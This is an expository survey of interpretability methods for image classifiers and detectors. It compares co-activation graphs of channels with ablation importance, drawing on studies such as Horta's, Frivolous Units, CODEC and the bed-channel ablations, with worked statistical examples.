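Accuracy at this task shows that the activations contain information about the attribute, but not that the attribute caused the mistake. Horta tried to check for causation by using image generators to change the attributes named in the explanations. The edits affected the predictions less than he had expected, possibly because the generated images were poor. The causal part of the explanations therefore has little support so far. The explanations also describe images rather than individual channels, which serve only as intermediate links.

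### Other graphs of neurons and channels

Other graphs define their nodes or edges differently. In the explanatory graph that Quanshi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, the nodes are patterns that correspond to object parts. Horta explains that the method separates the patterns mixed in each filter and records their spatial relations. One channel can therefore have several nodes, which suits polysemantic channels better than a single average does.

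Summit, a visualisation tool that Hohman and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses attribution graphs. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) says these graphs show associations between neurons and the substructures that affect the network's prediction. They therefore show something closer to contribution than to co-activation.

Mostafa and Mondal's own graph joins neurons that are often active together within a class. For each class, they select the neurons with the highest average activation. The edge weight is the sum, over all classes, of the share of the class's images on which both neurons exceed their averages for that class. An edge doesn't necessarily indicate a correlation, because two independent neurons that each exceed their averages on half of a class's images will both do so on 25% of them. They found that modularity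 was closely related to training accuracy, but they studied only fully connected layers.

*Functional Network* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) also studied fully connected networks. Its graphs were "small-world", meaning that nodes form tight clusters but short paths connect most pairs. The paper used the graphs to compare whole networks trained with and without techniques such as dropout, not to explain single neurons.

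In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) used a co-activation graph to draw similar channels close together on a plane. They tried 11 layouts, and one that did not use the graph gave the clearest pictures for their convolutional digit classifier.

The methods also differ in how they measure association and choose edges:

| Source | Association | Edges kept |
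|---|---|---|
| Horta and colleagues | Spearman correlation of averaged maps | Above 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Absolute Pearson correlation | Enough to connect every node, then the strongest up to a chosen density |
| Krug and colleagues | Cosine similarity of average maps for each class | Strongest 7.5% of pairs, plus links to isolated parts |
| *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* | Pearson correlation with its sign | The 20 strongest for each unit |

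Gross and Spieker applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions that earn rewards. Their network controlled a simulated taxi. They built one graph from the situations it encountered while completing one job and another from those while completing two. The communities in the two graphs overlapped by about 97%, but the neuron with the highest PageRank was in the first hidden layer in the one-job graph and in the third in the two-job graph.

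But the one-job graph used only 12 situations. With 12 independent observations, two unrelated neurons have a correlation above 0.3 about 17% of the time. With the 206 situations used for the two-job graph, this is very unlikely. The small sample could therefore partly explain the difference in the top-ranked neuron.

### Cars and traffic lights

Even with plenty of data, a strong edge can be misleading. Suppose a detector processes 1,000 street scenes, and each of two channels is either on or off in each scene:

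| | Traffic-light channel on | Traffic-light channel off |
|---|---|---|
| Car channel on | 400 | 100 |
| Car channel off | 100 | 400 |

Each channel is on in 500 scenes and off in 500, so the correlation is

$$r = \frac{400 \times 400 - 100 \times 100}{500 \times 500} = 0.6.$$

This is twice the threshold that Horta and colleagues used. But the edge may exist only because the two objects often appear in the same scenes, as with cows and grass. If the two channels are in the same layer of an ordinary convolutional network, they cannot affect each other while it processes an image.

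The experimenter can instead record activations for each object, using only the part of the map inside its box. Suppose the scenes contain 500 cars, 500 traffic lights and 2,000 other objects. The car channel is on only in the car boxes, and the traffic-light channel only in the traffic-light boxes. Across the 3,000 objects, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{0 \times 2000 - 500 \times 500}{500 \times 2500} = -0.2,$$

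so the edge disappears.

Now suppose a wheel channel is on in 450 of the car boxes and in 50 boxes around bicycles. Its correlation with the car channel is 0.88. Recording activations for each object therefore removes the edge between channels that respond to different objects in the same scene, but keeps it between channels that respond to the same object.

The result depends on which objects are included. If only cars and traffic lights were included, the correlation between their channels would be −1, because every box that activates one leaves the other off. The method also requires bounding boxes, either from annotators or from the detector. A box around a car may include part of a traffic light behind it, and values in deep layers depend on a large area beyond the box.

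It can also remove an edge between channels that affect the same prediction. For example, in the detector that used dogs as evidence for frisbees, a dog channel may be inactive inside the frisbee's box and still raise the frisbee's score. To find out whether a detector uses cars as evidence for traffic lights, an experimenter would have to ablate the car channel and measure the scores of the traffic-light boxes.

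### Common causes and partial correlation

Partial correlation measures how strongly two channels correlate once a third variable has been taken into account. For channels $A$ and $B$ and a third variable $Z$, it is

$$r_{AB \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AZ}\,r_{BZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AZ}^2)(1-r_{BZ}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that half of the 1,000 scenes are city streets, and that being a city street has a correlation of 0.775 with each of the two channels. The product of these correlations is 0.6, the same as the correlation between the channels. The partial correlation is therefore about 0, so city streets alone can account for the edge.

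The same formula applies when $Z$ is an earlier channel that both $A$ and $B$ receive as input. The shortcuts in residual blocks create a similar problem. Suppose a channel's map has a variance of 1 after averaging, and the next block adds an independent signal with a variance of 0.25. The averaged maps before and after the addition then have a correlation of 0.89, even if the new filter detects something unrelated.

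An obvious extension is to control for all other channels when calculating each edge. If $P$ is the inverse of the correlation matrix, the partial correlation between channels $i$ and $j$ is

$$r_{ij \cdot \text{rest}} = -\frac{P_{ij}}{\sqrt{P_{ii}P_{jj}}}.$$

Partial correlations are usually computed by inverting the channels' correlation matrix, which is difficult with thousands of channels. The inverse exists only if there are more images than channels and no channel is an exact linear combination of others. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* uses 1,000 samples for 4,096 units, so its correlation matrix has no inverse. Even with 10,000 images, a graph of 4,012 nodes requires estimates for about eight million pairs, and near-duplicate channels make the inverse very sensitive to small errors. Zhang and colleagues chose ordinary correlation partly because partial correlation is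 hard to estimate for so many neurons.

Statistical methods such as the graphical lasso can estimate direct associations by assuming that most pairs have none. But controlling for every channel can cause errors even with perfect data. If two channels are near-duplicates, controlling for one removes most of the other's correlation with everything else, so both may lose their edges to the class they help detect.

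Controlling for later channels can also create false edges. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are unrelated, and a later channel computes $A + B$. For any given value of the sum, a higher $A$ means a lower $B$, so their partial correlation is −1. It is safer to control for a few likely common causes, such as the type of scene, the objects present or an earlier channel that feeds both.

### Position and negative edges

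Horta and colleagues suggest giving each channel several nodes, one for each part of the image, to keep some of the information about position that averaging discards. Dividing every map into quarters would produce four times as many nodes and about 16 times as many pairs.

Krug and colleagues average the maps of each class position by position, instead of reducing each map to one number, so that spatial information is kept. This suits the digits in MNIST, which are centred in the image. It would work less well for street scenes, where cars appear in many places and their average map would be blurred. Recording activations for each object handles this better but leaves out the background.

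Horta and colleagues drop negative edges because PageRank and the Louvain algorithm are not designed for them. As a result, a channel whose activation is consistently low when the score for "ship" is high has no edge to "ship", just like a channel unrelated to ships. Horta and colleagues acknowledge that negative correlations can be informative and suggest storing them as a separate type of edge.

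Zhang and colleagues take absolute values, which keeps these edges but treats negative correlations like positive ones. Suppose a channel for daylight and a channel for darkness have a correlation of −0.8. They would have no edge under a threshold of 0.3 on positive correlations, but taking absolute values gives them a strong edge and may put them in the same community. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* avoids both problems by keeping the signs, and compares community-detection methods on the signed graphs.

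### Thresholds, datasets and stability

Horta and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 by trial and error, without a theoretical basis. They did not set it higher because that would have separated some classes from the rest of the graph. They acknowledge that the threshold influences the centrality scores and the communities. It keeps an edge of 0.31 and removes one of 0.29, although the difference may have no practical meaning.

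A significance test would not solve this problem. With 10,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, so almost every pair might pass. Keeping a fixed number of edges for each channel or a fixed share of all pairs makes graphs easier to compare, but that number or share is also arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues used several densities. Researchers can likewise use several thresholds and report only the rankings and communities that appear under most of them.

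The choice of images can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose an experimenter selects 100 street scenes with both cars and traffic lights, 100 with only cars, 100 with only traffic lights and 100 with neither. The correlation between the two channels falls from 0.6 to 0, although the detector is the same. On motorway scenes without traffic lights, the traffic-light channel would never be on, so its correlations would be undefined.

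A balanced image set helps separate channels that respond to different objects, while an ordinary set shows which channels are active together in normal use. The experimenter should balance the set by the labelled objects rather than by the channels' activations, because selecting equal numbers of images by activation would force the correlation to zero even for two channels that detect the same thing.

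Communities can also change from one run to the next because the Louvain algorithm may consider the nodes in a different order. Horta and colleagues ran it ten times on the MobileNetV2 graph and obtained the same communities every time. This rules out node order as a source of instability for that graph, but all ten runs used the same images, threshold and network.

A stricter test would be to draw new samples of images, rebuild the graph from each one and compare the communities. Normalised mutual information, which *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* uses to compare communities in adjacent layers, can measure the agreement. It is 1 for identical divisions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Retraining the network from different starting weights would test whether the same groups of classes reappear, but researchers would have to match the channels by their activations before comparing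 them.

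## Experiments that apply both measures to the same network

If the channels at the centre of a co-activation graph matter for accuracy, removing them should lower accuracy more than removing other channels. Researchers have tested this and some related predictions in image classifiers. No published study seems to compare the two measures channel by channel in an object detector.

### Removing channels in order of centrality

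Horta and colleagues used the three classifiers whose graphs they had already built. They calculated the centrality of every node, removed the most central channel from both the network and the graph, measured the accuracy, and repeated the process. They also did this in the opposite order, starting with the least central channel. The results depended on the centrality score:

| Classifier | Ordered by PageRank | Ordered by weighted degree |
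|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Removing central channels first did much more damage | Removing central channels first did a lot of damage |
| Clothing | Removing central channels first did much more damage | The opposite |
| Digits | Removing central channels first did much more damage | Both orders had similar effects |

Horta and colleagues conclude that PageRank may reveal important neurons, and suggest using it to choose channels for pruning. The PageRank and degree columns don't contradict each other, because the two measures can rank nodes differently. But they often rank nodes similarly, so the reversal for the clothing classifier is surprising. Either the rankings differed a great deal in that network, or the outcome depended on a few channels that the two measures ranked differently.

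The paper describes no run that removes channels in random order, so it compares central channels only with peripheral ones. Removing central channels might do no more damage than removing random ones if removing peripheral channels does unusually little. For example, a channel that outputs zero on every image has no edges, so it has the lowest possible PageRank, and setting it to zero changes nothing. A network with many such channels would show a gap between the two removal orders even if PageRank were unrelated to importance among the other channels.

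The paper also describes no control for layer depth. Suppose a network without shortcuts has one layer of 16 channels and another of 1,000, and the 16 channels with the highest centrality are all in the narrow layer. Removing them would block all information about the image, whereas removing 16 random channels would usually leave the narrow layer intact. Accuracy would collapse even if centrality were unrelated to importance within each layer. A fair control would remove as many random channels from each layer as were removed by centrality.

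Horta and colleagues suggest that removing central nodes is harmful because they lie in dense regions of the graph, where a removal can affect many other neurons. But the edges are correlations, not connections, so removing a channel need not change its neighbours. A channel with many close correlates might be easier to replace. Removing channels one after another can still do great damage, because it eventually removes the replacements too, as with A and B in the four-channel detector. The PageRank result is therefore evidence about groups of central channels, and it doesn't show that each one has high ablation importance.

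### Correlated channels and removable channels

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes prunability from redundancy. A set of units is prunable if removing it barely changes the network's outputs. A unit is redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer.

The prunability test is stricter than an accuracy test because it counts changes in the predicted labels. If an ablation makes 50 correct predictions wrong and 50 wrong ones correct among 5,000 images, accuracy stays the same but 2% of the predicted labels change.

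Casper and colleagues prove with simple constructions that either property can occur without the other. Take a unit with activity $u$ and an output weight of 1, so that the output is $u$. A second unit can join it in several ways without changing the output:

| Second unit | Output weights | Correlation | Change if the first is removed | Change if the second is removed | Change if both are removed |
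|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 1 and 0 | 1 | $-u$ | 0 | $-u$ |
| Unrelated to the first | 1 and 0 | 0 | $-u$ | 0 | $-u$ |
| Copy of the first | 5.5 and −4.5 | 1 | $-5.5u$ | $+4.5u$ | $-u$ |

In the last row, the two units are perfectly correlated, but removing either one changes the output far more than removing both. They are still redundant, because a designer could delete one and give the other a weight of 1. Ablating one unit has a large effect because it leaves the other's weight unchanged.

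A co-activation graph can also miss redundancy. Suppose 100 channels are independent and equally variable, and another channel in the same layer equals their sum. The sum channel is completely redundant, but its correlation with each of the others is only 0.1. If the graph's correlation threshold were 0.3, the sum channel would have no edges to them.

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of the standard to four times the standard to see how prunability and redundancy change with size. They measured prunability by how many randomly chosen units they could ablate before 20% of the labels changed. They measured redundancy with principal component analysis, which finds a smaller set of combined signals that accounts for most of the variation in a layer. If 60 signals account for 95% of the variation among 100 channels, 40 channels count as redundant.

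The main result is the gain, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. If a network has 20 prunable units out of 100 and the gain is 2.5, the doubled network has 50 out of 200, so their share rises from 20% to 25%. The gain was above 2 in every case except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly.

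Resistance to ablation and correlation between units didn't always increase together. In one set of AlexNets, wider networks were much more resistant to ablation, but their units were only slightly more correlated. Changing only the distribution of the starting weights made correlations rise much more with width and resistance rise less. Two networks of the same design can therefore differ in how well correlation predicts which units are safe to remove.

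The prunability test treated every position in a convolutional map as a separate unit, so it did not remove whole channels. It also removed units at random, so it measures a network's average robustness and cannot identify which units are dispensable.

### Testing groups from a graph

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* adds the control that the centrality experiment lacks. The team built two kinds of graph for several image classifiers. One linked channels throughout the network by their squared Spearman correlations, and the other linked channels in adjacent layers by the size of the weights between them, which required no images.

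They then used spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of groups with relatively little edge weight between them. They chose 16 groups for the small networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, and split each group by layer. They set all the weights in each resulting group to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from doing the same to 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They measured accuracy on images they had not used to calculate the correlations.

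Each group received a percentile $p_i$, which was low if the group did more damage than most of its random counterparts. The Fisher statistic combines the percentiles of all $n$ groups:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i.$$

If the graph were no better than chance, $F$ would be about 0.98. An effect measure compares the sizes of the drops by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all groups, where $x$ is a group's drop and $\mu$ is the average drop of its random counterparts. It is 1 when the drops are equal. A value of 1.129 means that a typical group did roughly 30% more damage than a random one.

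These are the results for the convolutional classifiers, with groups from a graph of the whole network:

| Classifier | Fisher, correlations | Effect, correlations | Fisher, weights | Effect, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.078 ± 0.061 | 1.29 | 0.837 ± 0.048 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.926 ± 0.032 | 1.50 | 0.682 ± 0.066 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.129 ± 0.026 | 2.54 | 1.205 ± 0.050 |
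| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.979 ± 0.017 | 1.42 | 0.926 ± 0.045 |

All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but several effect measures are below 1, which can happen because the logarithm gives low percentiles much more influence than high ones. If half of the groups did more damage than all 19 random groups and the other half did less than all 19, $F$ would be about 1.86. Some groups from the graphs were therefore unusually important, but belonging to a group was not a reliable sign of importance. VGG-16 was the only network in which the typical group from the correlation graph clearly did more damage than a random one.

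Groups based on correlations were not consistently better than groups based on weights. This weakens the case for co-activation, since weights can be read without running the network. Neither method is a substitute for ablation, and large weights alone are a poor guide to ablation importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with 10% expected by chance. However, a single weight is a much smaller unit than a channel, so this result may not hold for channels.

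*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* also tests whether the groups served particular classes. For each group, it subtracts the smallest drop in accuracy that ablation caused for any class from the largest. If the largest drop is 30 points, for trucks, and the smallest is 5, for cats, the range is 25 points. The average effect was below 1 for every network and grouping method, from 0.407 to 0.977, so the damage was usually spread more evenly across classes than the damage from random groups. Horta and colleagues found communities that separated animals from vehicles, but these ablation results are a reason not to assume that the channels in such a community serve only its classes.

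In another test, the team generated an image for each group to activate its channels as strongly as possible. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, groups from the correlation graph reached about twice the activation of random groups. This is partly a result of how the team formed the groups, since channels that are active together are likely to respond to the same image. The higher activation indicates that the channels share a response, while the ablations test whether the network depends on that response.

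### Contributions compared with activations

The graph methods group channels before measuring how they affect the output. Melander and colleagues instead estimate each channel's effect on the output for every image, then look for groups in those estimates. They call this method contribution decomposition (CODEC) and tested it mainly on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier.

They first calculate contributions with integrated gradients. This method changes the input step by step from a baseline to the real image and adds up the estimated effect of each change. If $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $y$ is the score of the class the network ranks highest, the unit's contribution with $m$ steps is

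$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|_k \left(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\right).$$

Melander and colleagues used ten steps. Taking several steps can reduce the error from saturation. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in ten equal steps and the later layers compute $\min(1, h)$. The slope is 1 at the first three steps (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9) and 0 at the rest, so the estimated contribution is $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$, close to the true effect of 1. With enough steps, the contributions in a layer add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score.

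Summing the contributions over all positions in a map gives one number for each channel in each image. The team did this for 50,000 images and found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

To find groups, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a small number of learned patterns. It approximates the contributions $c$ on an image as

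$$c \approx Dz,$$

where each column of $D$ is a pattern of channels, called a mode, and $z$ gives the strength of each mode on that image. The analysis used only positive contributions, with three times as many modes as channels. A threshold set weak modes to zero, so only some were active on each image. For comparison, the team trained another autoencoder on the activations. Both reconstructed their data about equally well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations. Better reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in the ablation results.

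For each ImageNet class, Melander and colleagues found the mode whose strength correlated best with the presence of that class. They ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode, a few percent at a time, and measured accuracy on that class and on a random other class. They also did the reverse, keeping only those channels.

For the class "black widow", using the two best modes to ablate 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left the other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, ablating channels from contribution modes was more selective than ablating channels from activation modes, and it took fewer channels to eliminate the chosen class.

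Selectivity here is the area between the two accuracy curves, divided by the area under the curve for the other class. If the areas were 0.2 for the chosen class and 0.6 for the other class, selectivity would be (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.67. Selectivity rose sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks of ResNet-50. In blocks 12 to 15, ablating channels from the combined modes for dogs eliminated the network's ability to recognise dogs while largely preserving its ability to recognise other classes.

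This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that knowing how channels affect the output helps to find the ones a class depends on. The advantage is expected because contributions, unlike activations, use gradients from the output. The ablations confirm that the estimates predict the effect of removing the channels.

The comparison has three limits as a test of co-activation graphs. Activation modes also describe channels that are active together, but they are not communities in a correlation graph, and such communities might have performed better or worse. The control was another class rather than random groups of channels. The ablation test used images from the same 50,000 that the team used to find the modes, so it does not show how well the chosen channels would do on new images.

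### Ranking channels by differences between classes

In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) provide a weaker test. They reduced each activation map to one number and ranked the channels of Inception-v3 by how much these numbers differed between classes. Removing the bottom 74% made the network 12.1% faster on an ordinary processor without lowering what they call mAP on ImageNet. ImageNet is a classification dataset, so this is not the mAP used for object detectors.

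The experiment suggests that many channels were dispensable, but the paper mainly compares its method with other pruning methods, not with random removal, so we can't tell how much the ranking helped. The score also compares images from two classes in pairs, so a channel with values of 0 and 5 on two cat images and 5 and 0 on two shark images gets a distance of 7.1, although its average is the same for both classes. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that a channel ranked low for the selected classes might still be useful for others.

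### When the measures agree

Ablation importance and co-activation are most likely to agree about a channel that correlates with a class's score, strongly affects that score and can't be replaced by another channel. They also agree about channels that are inactive on every image, which have no edges in the co-activation graph and no importance under zero ablation.

Ablation importance and co-activation graphs often disagree about duplicate channels, which have strong edges in the graph but may score near zero when ablated one at a time. Ablating duplicates together often resolves the disagreement, which is one reason the PageRank experiment can show large losses even if few of the channels matter individually.

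The two measures can also disagree about channels that carry information no other channel has. Such a channel may have only weak edges and so look peripheral in the graph, but removing it can do lasting damage. Later layers may also use a channel to suppress the class it responds to. Melander and colleagues found a possible example in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. In its deeper half, ablating the activation modes most correlated with a class harmed other classes more than that class. Although activity in those modes was a good sign that the class was present, it was a poor guide to what supported the prediction.

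### A procedure that combines both measures

An experimenter could use the graph to choose which channels to ablate together, as follows:

1. Build the graph from one set of images and keep another set for measuring accuracy.
2. Find communities and check that they remain similar under different thresholds and samples of images.
3. Ablate each channel separately, then ablate each community as a whole.
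4. Repeat the joint ablation with random groups that contain the same number of channels from each layer.
5. Compare both the drop in mAP and the interaction with the results for the random groups.

For groups of more than two channels, the interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops. Suppose a community contains six channels from one layer of a detector. Removing each one lowers mAP by 0.1 points, and removing all six lowers it by 4.0 points, so the interaction is 3.4 points. If removing each of 99 random groups of six channels from that layer lowers mAP by 0.3 to 1.5 points, then removing the community lowers it more than removing any random group, which gives a p-value of 1/100.

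The large interaction suggests that the six channels can replace one another. The random groups' interactions are still needed for comparison, because a detector may work without any one channel but fail without any six. If the random groups have similar interactions, the community's interaction is not evidence that its members replace one another more than other channels do.

If the community's joint drop is no larger than that of the random groups, the result is harder to interpret, because later layers may not use the channels or a channel outside the community may carry the same information. Repeating the ablation with the community's nearest neighbours included can test for such a substitute.

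The random groups should also be about as active as the community. Otherwise, a community of very active channels could do more damage under zero ablation because zeroing it removes more of the signal. Mean ablation reduces this problem but does not correct for differences in how much the channels vary. A test of whether a community matters for detecting trucks in particular should also include the AP of other classes, as Melander and colleagues did with classification accuracy.

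The number of random groups determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.05 with 19 groups. If an experimenter tests 50 communities and only one stands out, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 random groups. At the speed that Lan and colleagues measured for YOLOX-S, testing 50 communities on COCO's validation set would take about 52 days with 999 random groups each, compared with about 25 hours with 19 each. Communities of the same size in the same layer can share random groups. The Fisher statistic can test whether the communities as a whole do more damage than expected by chance.

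Gradient estimates can't replace the joint ablations. If each gradient comes from the intact network, the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so the estimated interaction is always zero. Gradient estimates can still help in choosing which communities to test first.

The single ablations in step 3 should cover every channel, including those without edges, because an isolated channel will never be part of a community found from the graph. They also provide data for the comparison that is missing for object detectors. The experimenter can calculate the rank correlation between the channels' importance and centrality scores within each layer, then repeat the calculation with new images and a retrained detector.

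## Whether an important channel shows an interpretable feature

Ablation may show that a detector depends on a channel, and the co-activation graph may link that channel to the class "truck", but the channel could still respond to wheels, to roads, or to a mixture that nobody can name. Telling these apart requires a measure of interpretability, and the common measures can disagree about the same channel.

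### Class selectivity

The simplest measure compares a channel's average activation on its preferred class with its average on the other classes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, define class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. They first average each activation map over its positions. Because a ReLU prevents negative activations, the score runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for only one class).

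A channel can respond to a clear feature and still have a moderate selectivity score. For example, if a wheel channel averages 4 on cars, trucks, buses and bicycles and 0 on the other six classes in a dataset, its average outside the preferred class is 12/9 = 1.33 and its selectivity is 0.5. A channel that responds to blue sky may score 1 if only the aeroplane photographs contain sky, although it does not detect aeroplanes. The score also does not measure the strength of the response, so a channel that averages 0.01 on one class and 0 on the rest scores 1 too.

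An image given to a detector may contain objects of several classes, so the experimenter would have to average activations inside the box around each object. This has the drawbacks already described for co-activation graphs.

### Concept alignment

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a channel's activation map with image regions that people have labelled. It treats the channel as active wherever its value exceeds a high threshold. If $M_c(x)$ is the set of active positions of channel $c$ in image $x$, and $L_k(x)$ is the set of positions labelled with concept $k$, their alignment is

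$$\text{IoU}_{c,k} = \frac{\sum_x |M_c(x) \cap L_k(x)|}{\sum_x |M_c(x) \cup L_k(x)|}.$$

This is the same ratio that evaluators use for boxes, but computed over the whole dataset. If a channel is active on 10,000 pixels, 6,000 of which belong to wheels, and wheels cover 14,000 pixels in total, the IoU is 6,000/18,000, or 0.33. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

The result depends on the available labels. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, used 1,198 concepts, but a channel that detects a feature outside such a list has no correct label to match. IoU is also low for a channel that detects only part of a labelled object. For example, if wheels cover about 14,000 pixels and a channel is active on only 2,000 of them, all at the centres of the wheels, its IoU with "wheel" is 0.14.

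Listing only the best-matching concept can hide a second one. Suppose wheels and cat faces each cover 10,000 pixels, and a channel is active on exactly those 20,000 pixels. Its IoU with each concept is 0.5, which is higher than the first wheel channel's. An experimenter might label it "wheel" without noticing that it also responds to cat faces.

### Predicting a channel's response

Another approach tests whether people can predict what activates a channel. The experimenter shows participants some images that activate it strongly and others that barely activate it, then asks which of two new images activates it more. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time on average, and would get 15 or more right out of 20 only about 2% of the time.

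This test requires no list of concepts, and participants can pass it without naming the feature. But if it uses only images with very high or very low activations, success doesn't show that people understand what produces the values in between. Participants may also succeed for the wrong reason. If every image that strongly activates a ski channel shows snow, choosing the whiter image works as well as looking for skis.

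Experimenters can also show participants feature visualisations, synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts step by step until they activate the channel as strongly as possible. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, *Don't trust your eyes*, among the evidence that such methods can produce compelling images only weakly connected to the network's computation. The algorithm can produce patterns that never occur in photographs, and a channel's response to them may have little to do with its response to ordinary images. Experimenters can check for this by testing participants' predictions on real photographs, because a misleading visualisation should not improve those predictions.

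### Selectivity and overall performance

The dispute about whether selective channels matter began with Morcos and colleagues. They ablated channels one at a time in image classifiers and compared each channel's selectivity with the resulting increase in test loss. In a fully connected digit classifier, the Spearman correlation between the two was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units barely changed the loss. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to increase the loss less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

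Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Differences between layers may also have contributed to the overall correlation, because selectivity increased with depth and ablations in early layers did more damage.

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation because it damaged CIFAR-10 networks less than mean ablation did when they removed many channels. Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2.

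They also found that batch normalisation made channels less selective and networks more resistant to ablation. They suggested that highly selective channels might even harm performance, and warned that explaining a network through such channels could be misleading. However, they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as wheels, and said their results might not apply to features.

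### The bed channel

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 scene types, and ablated one channel at a time.

One channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". With 200 test images per class, the drops in these two classes amount to 76 images, roughly half of the overall drop of about 146 out of 73,000 images across all 365 classes.

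Another channel responded to waterfalls, and removing it lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in the fifth layer, removing just that channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. However, no single ablation in the three layers examined lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues recorded losses of accuracy as negative numbers, so the correlations in the paper are easy to misread. Ablating more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. Channels that aligned closely with a concept followed the same pattern, though the correlation with damage to the worst-hit class was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such channels contribute to many classes, as a channel that detects wheels would.

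Zhou and colleagues called the link between selectivity and the worst class drop particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, called it relatively weak and reported a correlation of about 0.22. Selectivity therefore accounts for roughly 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in the channels' ranks. Some highly selective channels were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

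### The bias from choosing the worst-hit class

Picking the largest drop among hundreds of classes exaggerates the damage. Suppose an ablation only changes answers at random, and in each class of 200 test images it spoils five correct answers and corrects five wrong ones on average. The net change in a class then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 images, or 1.6 percentage points. Among 365 such classes, the worst would typically lose about 5 points by chance.

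The bias is larger for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 validation images in each. At the same rate of random changes, the worst class would lose about 10 points.

The losses of 23 and 50 points on Places are too large for this bias to plausibly explain. For chance alone to produce even a 10-point loss there, removing one channel would have to randomly change more than a fifth of all answers, which seems unlikely. Using one set of images to choose the worst-hit class and another to measure its drop avoids the bias, as it does for rankings of channels.

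Zhou and colleagues included a control that addresses part of the problem. They rotated the channels' activations into random mixtures, set one mixture to zero, and rotated the result back. For example, if channel $a$ responds to wheels and channel $b$ to fur, a 45-degree rotation produces the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt{2}$. On an image with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, zeroing the first mixture and rotating back gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$. This weakens the wheel signal and distorts the fur signal, whereas zeroing $a$ removes the wheel signal and leaves the fur signal unchanged.

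In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, ablating a single channel did more damage to the worst-hit class than ablating a random mixture of channels. Zhou and colleagues picked the worst-hit class for both channels and mixtures, so selection bias alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that single channels in these classifiers carried information about particular classes, and that arbitrary mixtures would have carried less.

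### Predicting which class a channel serves

A useful label should help predict which class an ablation will harm. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets on Places from different starting weights. They used the fifth-layer channels of three networks to fit a simple model that predicts the class each ablation harms most, then tested it on the other two.

The model correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.67% of channels using concept alignment, 38.28% using correlations with class probabilities, and 38.08% using class selectivity. Random guessing among 365 classes would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so all three contain useful information. The paper gives no result for always naming the most common worst-hit class, which would be a stricter comparison.

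Zhou and colleagues conclude that concept alignment performed best, but the differences are tiny. The layer has 256 channels in each of the two test networks, so the three figures correspond to about 198, 196 and 195 correct predictions out of 512.

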